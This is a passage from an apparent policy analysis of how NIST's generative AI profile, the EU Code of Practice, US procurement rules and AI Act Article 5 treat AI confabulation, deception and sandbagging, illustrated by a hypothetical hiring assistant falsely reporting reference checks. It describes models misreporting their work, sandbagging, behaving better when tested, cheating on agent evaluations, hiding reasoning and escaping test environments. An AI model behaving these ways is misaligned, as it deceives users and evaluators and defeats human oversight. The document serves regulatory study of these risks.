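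The profile contains 212 suggested actions, and NIST tags 18 of them with confabulation: three under Govern, none under Map, ten under Measure and five under Manage. The last column of the table below shows how each of the 18 applies to the hypothetical hiring assistant.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the assistant's provider could do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum performance thresholds and review them before approving a release | Refuse to release the assistant if more than 1 in 100 notes contains a false statement |
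| GV-4.1-001 | Have policies for continually improving risk measurement, including ways to explain opaque systems | Review its tests every quarter and add the errors that earlier tests missed |
| GV-5.1-002 | Document for users, in advance, how they will interact with the system | Explain to recruiters before their first session that software writes the notes and can get facts wrong |
| MS-2.3-001 | Consider a model's benchmark results before fine-tuning it or connecting it to a document search | Compare how often several models make errors when they summarise a CV |
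| MS-2.3-002 | Test claims about a model's capabilities with validated methods | Have the assistant contact volunteer referees before advertising reference checks |
| MS-2.3-004 | Use a purpose-built test environment, such as NIST's Dioptra software | Run invented applicants through a separate copy of the product |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid generalising from narrow or anecdotal tests | Test notes on nurses and drivers as well as on engineers |
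| MS-2.5-003 | Verify sources and citations in outputs, before release and afterwards | Compare a sample of notes with the email and call records |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor its outputs and repair errors after security anomalies | Tamper with the email connection in a test and see whether the assistant stops issuing notes |
| MS-2.9-001 | Apply techniques for explaining outputs and document the results | Change one detail in an application and record how the note changes |
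| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the error in each metric and show that it measures the intended concept | Ask whether "92% correct" includes anything about the notes |
| MS-3.2-001 | Set up a process for identifying new risks, with outside participants | Ask recruiters and researchers which false claims its tests would miss |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate performance in real-world conditions | Check notes from live job openings |
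| MG-2.2-009 | Consider responsible uses of synthetic data | Train on invented applications whose patterns match those of real ones |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or retire pre-trained models that perform outside set limits | Replace the model if false statements exceed the release threshold |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor the system after release and evaluate whether the monitoring works | Plant errors in some notes and count how many the reviewers find |
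| MG-4.1-004 | Use active learning, in which a system selects informative cases for people to label, to find failures | Send reviewers the notes that the system rates as least certain |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record errors, near misses and negative impacts | Log false notes even when a recruiter noticed them in time |

NIST lets the organisation set the figures, much as Article 15 does. The 1 in 100 threshold is an invented example, and a provider could set it at 1 in 5 and still say it had followed GV-1.3-002.

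The tags are also an unreliable guide to which actions address confabulation. Two of NIST's suggested Map actions would help a great deal: comparing outputs with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003). NIST tags both only with information integrity, a tag it also gives to many actions about tracing where content came from. A team that filtered the tables by "confabulation" would miss both Map actions. MG-3.2-005, which includes filters against false content, also lacks the confabulation tag.

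None of the 212 actions involves testing whether a model deceives people, sandbags or misreports its own work. The word "deceive" appears only once in the tables, in MS-4.2-001, where it refers to attempts to fool techniques that record where content came from, such as watermarks. GV-1.3-001 lists "untruthful output" among the factors for setting risk levels, but groups it with obscene, offensive and invalid output.

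A few actions could still expose deception by accident. MS-4.2-002 recommends real-world evaluation because some problems "might not surface in controlled and optimized testing environments". NIST probably had ordinary differences between a laboratory and a workplace in mind, but the same comparison could reveal a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. It could also reveal sandbagging, if the model performed better in the workplace than in the laboratory. NIST suggests no method for telling whether the model, the test data or poor elicitation caused a gap between the two results.

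### How the score can reward guessing

MS-2.13-001 concerns whether a metric measures the right thing. This matters for confabulation because the most common way of scoring question-and-answer tests encourages it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first half is about training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern, so a model that saw such a fact at most once in training cannot work it out from other facts. The paper shows that models can be expected to make errors on these facts even if the training data contain no mistakes. NIST's reference list includes an earlier paper by Kalai on the same theme.

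Most prominent benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses gets the higher score, so developers who choose models by this score favor models that guess.

Suppose two invented models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers everything. Model B abstains when it is unsure.

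| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 680 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 70 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 250 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of 1,000) | 70% | 68% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 30% | 9.3% |
| Score if each error costs one point | 400 | 610 |

A's accuracy is two percentage points higher than B's, but with a one-point penalty per error, B scores 610 and A scores 400. A gives 20 more right answers than B and 230 more wrong ones, or 11.5 extra errors for each extra right answer. With a penalty of k points per error, A scores 700 − 300k and B scores 680 − 70k, so A is ahead only if k is below 20/230, or about 0.09. Few people who rely on the answers for anything important would choose a penalty that low.

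Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in a test's instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. To maximize its score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain. A threshold of 50% gives the one-point penalty in the table. At 75%, the penalty is three points, and A's score falls to −200 while B still has 470.

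The choice of t is another judgement about which errors matter, like the weight of a missed melanoma in the previous section. Announcing t at least makes that judgement visible. However, a model can become useless by abstaining too often. A third model that answered only ten questions, all correctly, would make no errors and score 10.

Scoring with abstention discourages bluffing, so it favours honesty more than plain accuracy does, but it still doesn't measure honesty. A wrong answer gets the same penalty whether the model guessed or contradicted something it represented as true, and telling these apart takes a different kind of test. The score also can't show whether B was really unsure on all 250 questions. If B knew the answers to 40 of them and claimed not to, it lost 40 points, but the results look the same as if it hadn't known them.

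### The hiring assistant under the profile

The assistant's false line about references counts as confabulation whether the model was just completing a familiar form or wrote the line despite what its own log showed. NIST's explanation of what causes confabulation fits the first case much better. But NIST's longer description of confabulation fits the second case at least as well as the first, because the line contradicts something earlier in the same context.

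This broad category helps the employer, who can deal with the false notes without first establishing what the model represented as true. In both versions, the employer can guard against them simply by having the software delete the line unless the log records a reply from a referee.

The provider's own checks could also catch false claims without a theory of what causes them. MS-2.5-003 is about sources and citations, but a claimed reference check supports a recruiter's note much as a citation would, so it is reasonable to verify it in the same way. If every note contains a false claim, a reviewer will find the problem in the first one they check. If only 1 note in 100 does, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

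How the provider should fix the model depends on the cause. If the model completed a familiar form, clearer instructions or access to the call records might be enough. In the second version, the model already had the relevant record, so more information may not help. The provider would need to find out whether training rewarded notes that looked complete. It might also want to look for similar claims, because a model that hides one failure could hide others that no filter covers. NIST's explanation techniques in MS-2.9-001 might help with this, but the action doesn't direct a team to look for it.

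The choice of metric also affects the notes. If the provider counts completed reference checks, the false note "References checked" and the admission "I could not contact the referees" both score zero, because no check took place. If the metric deducts one point for each false claim, 1,000 false notes score −1,000, while 1,000 admissions score zero. Only the second metric gives the provider a reason to prefer the truthful assistant.

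The profile sets no consequences for a provider that does none of this. A customer could write the actions into a contract and would then have a claim for breach if the provider ignored them.

### The US federal position since 2024

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place. In April 2026, NIST's publication record still listed the July 2024 text, credited to Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024).

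NIST is revising its general framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In August 2026, the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) described a revised version as "in progress". The overview page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, had a similar notice in June.

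The instruction names the framework but not the generative AI profile. If NIST made the same cuts to the profile, the confabulation category could stay almost unchanged, because neither its definition nor its description uses the word "misinformation". The information integrity category would need more rewriting, which could affect the fact-checking actions in Map, since they are tagged only with information integrity.

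NIST has found a related problem in its own tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to do tasks such as fixing software. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, describes how CAISI looked for cheating in past evaluations. It built a tool that used a language model to read transcripts of what each agent had done.

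The search found several examples of two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", an agent obtains information that reveals the answer, such as a solution published online. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing the task as intended. People reviewed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so the individual cases are fairly reliable. They are weaker evidence of how common cheating is, because CAISI had collected the records for other purposes and the models and number of attempts therefore differ between benchmarks. Human review of the flagged cases also cannot show how many the tool missed.

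Cheating of this kind makes a model look better than it is, the opposite of sandbagging. If an agent passed 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 9 of those 60, its honest result would be 51%. The 60% score would mislead readers even if the agent never made a false statement. If the agent also reported that it had solved those nine tasks properly, it would be misreporting. The NIST profile does not include an action for reading transcripts to find either behaviour, although checking that a metric measures the intended concept, as in MS-2.13-001, arguably requires it.

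The federal government has gone further as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued instructions that December in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Under the first principle, truth-seeking, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" (Vought, 2025). They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). Lawfare summarises the second principle, ideological neutrality, as a ban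 on manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

These rules have consequences that the NIST profile lacks. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, and must also review existing contracts and modify any that don't comply. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use policies. A company whose model violates the principles could lose federal business, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises vendors to study the new contract clauses because of the risk of termination. In a May 2026 letter on its own purchasing, the Department of Energy (2026) covered the memo and described the two principles as ones that agencies must enforce.

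"Truthful" could mean either accurate or honest. The order's emphasis on historical accuracy and science suggests it means accurate, and an honest model that repeated an outdated fact would seem to fall short. But no language model is right every time, so a literal reading would put every vendor in breach. Agencies will presumably look at a model's general behaviour, and the order's title suggests that political bias will concern them more than invented reference checks.

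The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is closer to honesty. A model that gave a confident answer despite contradictory evidence would breach it even if the answer were right. An agency that compared the two models on accuracy alone would buy model A, even though model B fits the duty better.

If a federal agency bought the hiring assistant, "references checked" would be an untruthful answer to a request for facts about a candidate, whatever caused it. The agency could demand a correction or end the contract. A private employer with the same product would have those rights only if it had negotiated them.

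## Checking for deception and sandbagging under the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice calls, to a limited extent, for tests of whether a model deceives people, which neither Article 15 nor the NIST profile does. Its Safety and Security chapter, called the Code here, defines deception and requires companies to guard against sandbagging when they evaluate a model. But the Code applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of its provisions on deception protect the people who test a model more than the people who use it.

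### A definition based on effect and pattern

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts in working groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition explicitly includes behaviour that serves "goals that involve evading oversight", such as under-performing when a model detects that it is being evaluated.

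To apply this definition, an evaluator needs evidence that people came to believe something false and that this was part of a pattern. Suppose a coding assistant completes 1,000 jobs, each with at least one failed software test, and in 300 of them reports that every test passed. If the programmers believed those reports, the assistant deceived them, whatever caused it to write them. One such report in 1,000 jobs would probably not be systematic, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for a pattern.

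Behaviour with no identifiable goal can count as deception, so the mention of goals does not make intent a requirement. The glossary specifies that "including" introduces a minimum list to which other items can be added. Evading oversight is on that list, so it always counts as deception.

A company could still argue for a narrower reading that leaves out honest errors, such as a chatbot giving every patient the same outdated dose. The Code lists hallucination separately, which suggests the drafters did not have such errors in mind. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting its terms in light of systemic risk.

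The word "sandbagging" appears only in an appendix on testing. The Code does not define it, though the glossary's example describes it well enough. Open refusals can also lower a model's score, but they are a different problem because anyone who reads the answers can see them. The Code covers them separately by requiring that evaluators have enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

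An accuracy rule such as Article 15 is poorly suited to dealing with sandbagging, but sandbagging is one of the worst problems for the Code because the Code's evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that trusts an artificially low score may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Deception at each step of the assessment

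A company that has signed the Code carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it takes measures to reduce them and assesses the model again. It then describes the process in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. Deception comes up at every step, but some of the provisions that mention it are duties and others are only examples of what a company could do.

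| Step | Provision | Connection with deception | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Appendix 1.3.1 | Abilities to deceive, recognise evaluations and evade oversight | Companies must consider them as possible sources of risk |
| Identify risks | Appendix 1.3.2 | A tendency to deceive and, separately, a tendency to "hallucinate" | Companies must consider them as possible sources of risk |
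| Identify risks | Appendix 1.4 | Deception as a route to loss of control or harmful manipulation | Companies must always assess both risks |
| Test | Appendix 3.2 | Sandbagging and other deception during evaluations | Duty to minimise the risk |
| Test | Glossary entry on internal validity | Readable reasoning, inspection of transcripts, ability to evade oversight | Examples of how to meet a duty |
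| Decide | Measure 4.1 | A tendency to deceive as part of a risk tier | Optional |
| Reduce risks | Measure 5.1 | Training data that could lead to unfaithful reasoning traces | Example |
| Report | Measure 7.5 | Reasoning that people find harder to read | Example of what to report |
| Monitor after release | Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators' access to the model's reasoning | Duty, except for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one |

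The appendices on risk sources separate several things that NIST combines under confabulation: a tendency to manipulate or deceive, hallucination, and "lack of performance reliability". The Code groups hallucination with producing misinformation and obscuring sources. Lack of performance reliability comes closest to accuracy in the Article 15 sense. A company can therefore record that its model invents citations without having to claim that the model deceives anyone. But it only has to consider whether these tendencies contribute to a systemic risk, and has no duty to reduce hallucination for its own sake.

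Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Deception appears in the descriptions of the last two.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Deception could contribute to it if, for example, a model falsely reported to its supervisors that it had stopped a task. Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The strategy could belong to a person who uses the model to run a propaganda campaign, so "strategic" does not necessarily imply that the model itself has intent.

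### Testing a model that might sandbag

Appendix 3.2 contains the Code's most specific duty on deception. In a full assessment, the company must use techniques that minimise the risk of poor elicitation and of "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". It might give the model more computing time per question or better tools, change the prompts, or fine-tune it.

Suppose a company puts a model in a higher risk tier if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 35% with ordinary prompts and 55% after a short round of fine-tuning. The company should use the 55% result, which puts the model in the higher tier. The gap of 20 percentage points does not prove that the model was sandbagging, since the fine-tuning may have taught it something new or made it better at using the tools. But the company doesn't need to know what caused the gap to choose the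 right tier.

The techniques must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, "beyond best practice". This is stricter than the accepted good practice in the Commission's request for standards under Article 15, so signatories would find it harder to argue that methods for detecting whether a model recognises a test are too experimental to use.

The company's tests must also match the conditions in which it expects people to use the model, including the tools and surrounding software. This mainly makes the results more realistic, but it may also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

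The requirements of Appendix 3 do not apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations, often automated, that companies run between full assessments. If a model began to sandbag after an update, a quick automated test could miss it. A material change in the model's propensities requires a new Model Report and full assessment, but the company first has to notice the change.

The Code exempts a model from some duties, including external evaluation, if it is similarly safe to an earlier model or safer. One condition is that it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks. A sandbagging model could meet that condition by hiding its abilities. The Code closes this gap by requiring the company to run those benchmarks under the Code's normal evaluation rules, which include the duty to minimise deception.

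### Reading the model's reasoning

Several provisions rely on the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. If the hiring assistant wrote "no way to contact referees, will say checked" in its chain of thought, an evaluator who read it would have much better evidence of dishonesty than the finished note provides.

Reading the chain of thought is one way for a company to show that its evaluations have internal validity, which roughly means that the results are accurate and free from flaws in method. Samwald and colleagues also mention inspecting transcripts in detail, repeating tests under different conditions, and measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight. These are only examples, so a company could try to demonstrate internal validity by other means, such as large samples and statistical tests.

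A chain of thought is useful to an evaluator only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Measure 5.1 suggests removing training data that might cause a model to write unfaithful chains of thought, and also mentions new methods for making this reasoning more transparent.

If a company trains a model on examples of lies that its evaluators caught, the model may stop telling those lies but keep telling others that look different. Its test results would then improve even though it still lied. The Code's example of a limitation that belongs in the Model Report is training on undesirable behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify.

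Even an honest chain of thought isn't useful if people cannot read it, and a model might write in abbreviations or a mixture of languages that people cannot follow. Under Measure 7.5, the company must tell the AI Office about material changes that affect how it manages risk, such as the chain of thought becoming less legible to humans. The company does not have to make the reasoning legible again, but it must still be able to justify why the model's risks are acceptable.

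After release, Measure 3.5 also requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, its chains of thought where these exist, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. An evaluator can compare the two versions to see whether a low score comes from a lack of ability or from training that makes the model refuse.

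The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without their permission, which makes it less likely that a later model will recognise the tests. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

The Model Report must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misreports its work in 5% of its outputs, five random samples have only about a 23% chance of including a case, while 60 samples would have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must in any case include particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

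### What the Code leaves out

The Code has no metric or pass mark for honesty. A company must divide each of the four named risks into tiers defined by what a model can do. It "may additionally incorporate" propensities, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose two models are equally good at planning, hacking and persuading people. In 1,000 test tasks, one gives its supervisor a false report once and the other does so 100 times. If the company defines its tiers only by capabilities, both models are in the same tier.

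The second model's record would still matter to some extent. When the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must consider everything it learned in its evaluations, which also cover propensities relevant to the risk. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as poor elicitation. But the Code sets no fixed consequence for any particular rate of false reports, so two companies could look at the same 100 false reports and reach opposite decisions.

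The Code also imposes no general duty of honesty to users. The nearest provision, Measure 7.1, requires the company to give the AI Office a specification of how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow. If honesty is one of those principles, the AI Office can compare that aim with the test results, but a specification that left honesty out would still be complete.

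The Code of Practice also has a Transparency chapter, which covers general-purpose models more widely. It requires a company's documents about a model to be accurate, but not the model's answers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's documentation form covers licensing, technical specifications, approved uses, training methods, data and energy use, among other things. No category in that summary covers how often a model gives false answers or misreports its work. Companies that build products on the model can request documentation and should normally get it within 14 days. They may have to ask specifically about honesty, and they would have some basis for doing so because Article 53 entitles them to information about the model's limitations.

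The Code's incident rules require companies to report specific harms. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. It does not have to report deception that causes none of the listed harms, however often it happens.

### The hiring assistant under the Code

The Code covers the hiring assistant's false line about references only if the model behind the assistant carries systemic risk and the false line contributes to a systemic risk. If the software company built the assistant on a small model, the first condition fails and the Code does not apply, even though the recruiters would be just as misled.

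If the model is covered, the false claim counts as deception under the Code's definition, whatever caused it, because it appears in every note. The cause matters at the next stage, when the model's developer has to connect the behaviour with a risk.

If the log shows that the model found no way to contact referees but claimed to have done the checks anyway, the relevant risk is loss of control. A model that falsely reports a reference check might also falsely report that it had run a safety test or deleted a file. The developer should treat the notes as evidence about the model's propensities and look for similar behaviour elsewhere. Harmful manipulation fits less well, because the assistant was not targeting a large population and a recruiter is probably not the kind of high-stakes decision-maker the drafters had in mind.

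If the model merely confabulated the line, the link to any of the four named risks is weak. Confabulation might still raise a risk to fundamental rights, for instance if candidates with invented work histories systematically displaced honest ones. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that the third version of the Code had made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary".

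The final Code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible systemic risks, and the examples include discrimination and "false content". Each company then decides which of those risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can also write "references checked" without checking anything. A company would therefore have a good argument for not classifying this problem as a systemic risk.

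The developer might never hear about the notes. It must monitor its model after release, but it has direct access only to products it provides or uses itself, and the hiring assistant belongs to another company. Suggested ways to fill that gap include user feedback and reporting channels. The software company could also contact the AI Office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models.

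Even if the developer investigated the notes and described them in its next Model Report, the Code would not require the software company to correct any of them.

### Who has signed, and what outsiders can see

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The more than 180 organisations mentioned in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

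A developer that has not signed the Code still has legal duties under Article 55 of the Act, but the Code's definition of deception and Appendix 3.2 do not bind it. According to the Code's statement of objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Outsiders have limited information about how signatories handle sandbagging. A company's Model Report must explain how it elicited the model's abilities in each evaluation, and the AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and safety measures only at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A company could therefore publish a sentence saying that it had tested for sandbagging,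 but disclose the method, the number of tests and the size of any gap it found only to the AI Office.

An open letter to EU leaders makes a related criticism. Its organisers include The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

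The Code largely supports this description, since the company selects the tests, defines the risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators are the main check on the company. It normally has to involve them both before and after release, but it may proceed without them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A company that proceeds without independent evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

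### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

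One set of requests was about training data and copyright. The other, according to Mondaq, covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Evidence of deception would most likely turn up in evaluations and monitoring, but the Commission has not named the companies, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to give details of what they supplied. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

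The Commission made a second round of requests in October, contacting OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of hacking incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had accessed the systems of three organisations without authorisation. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner had given Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation.

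Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Regnier rejected this in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with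 Hugging Face.

This matters for sandbagging, which by definition happens in tests, often before a model is on the market. If the Act applied only after an escape, it would not cover a model that misled its evaluators but stayed inside the test environment until that model was released. The Code goes further, because its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that commitment.

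The incidents are not clear examples of deception. A model that breaks into another company's servers may not have deceived anyone, and the hacking fits more easily under loss of control or cyberattacks. It would count as deception if, for example, the agents had systematically hidden their actions from the people monitoring them.

Later questions from the Commission come closer to the Code's provisions on deception. Uuk relays a November report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Most of the questions were about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. But the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Code gives loss of legibility as an example of something a Model Report should mention. If a signatory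 knew that it could no longer follow its model's reasoning and left this out of the report, it would struggle to claim that it had complied with Measure 7.5.

The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

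The European Commission's *Article 92* describes the AI Office's power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, which means the office does not have to rely on what companies report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July 2026, specifies the access the office can demand. This can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. With the weights, the AI Office could fine-tune a model to see whether hidden abilities appear, much as Appendix 3.2 suggests companies do.

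The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, so the company would have no record of the test questions and could not train its next model on them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

It is less certain how often the AI Office can use these powers. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, which Benifei considered far too few for the risks involved. The EU had also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and an EU official told AFP this could happen again.

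## Applying manipulation bans and incident-reporting laws to a model that deceives

Companies that sign the Code agree to check for deception, but the Code sets no fixed consequence if they find it. Two kinds of law explicitly mention deception and carry penalties. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some AI systems that use deceptive techniques on people. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Most of the lies a model might tell an ordinary user fall under neither.

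### What Article 5 bans

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025 and covers every kind of AI system, including the general chatbots that Article 15 leaves out. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from the same month and do not bind the courts, set out four conditions for the ban. A regulator must establish all four, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

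| Condition | What a regulator must show | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Market or use | A company placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it | No |
| Technique | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Not for deceptive techniques, according to the Commission |
| Distorted behaviour | The technique had the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they made one they would not otherwise have made | No, the effect is enough |
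| Significant harm | The decision caused significant harm to that person or to others, or was reasonably likely to | No, but it matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm |

The Act does not define "deceptive technique". The Commission takes the term to mean presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. The Code also defines deception by its effect, but it requires a systematic pattern of false beliefs and does not require anyone to act on them.

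The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the broader wording, which includes deceptive techniques, to amendments from the European Parliament.

The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and "purposefully" could apply to both adjectives or only to the first. The Commission applies it only to "manipulative". A company facing a fine would presumably argue that it applies to both, and could point out that the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. But this argument might not help the company much, because the Commission counts a manipulative technique as purposeful if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, whether or not the company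 or the system meant any harm.

To judge whether behaviour has been distorted, the Commission draws on EU consumer law, which requires only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. According to the EU's Court of Justice, accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. The used-car chatbot from the first section could therefore count as misleading under this approach, even though its reply was literally true.

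The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission gives bruises and temporary discomfort as examples of harm too minor for the ban, and suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also expects the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. If a shopping chatbot tricks a million people into each paying €1 too much, they lose €1 million in total, but the ban probably does not apply because no single customer has suffered significant harm.

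A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

### Deception that no human intended

In its guidelines, the Commission says the ban "may also cover AI systems that deceive individuals without any human intending them to". A system can learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance on the task its developer gave it. For instance, a developer might reward a sales chatbot for each sale during training. If customers buy more often when the chatbot claims that stock is running out, it may learn to make that claim whether or not it is true, even though nobody told it to lie.

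The Commission applies the same reasoning to a well-being chatbot whose provider wants it to promote a healthy lifestyle. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some can be expected to follow this advice and have a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend this. The provider's failure to take preventive measures counts against it. Providers of general-purpose chatbots must also build in reasonable safeguards against deceptive behaviour before release.

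In another of the Commission's examples, a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this especially dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and writes that it "may be prohibited if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harms". This goes well beyond Article 15, which covers such a system only under a strained reading of "perform consistently". The system in the example hides bad behaviour, but one that sandbags to hide a dangerous ability would mislead an evaluator in much the same way.

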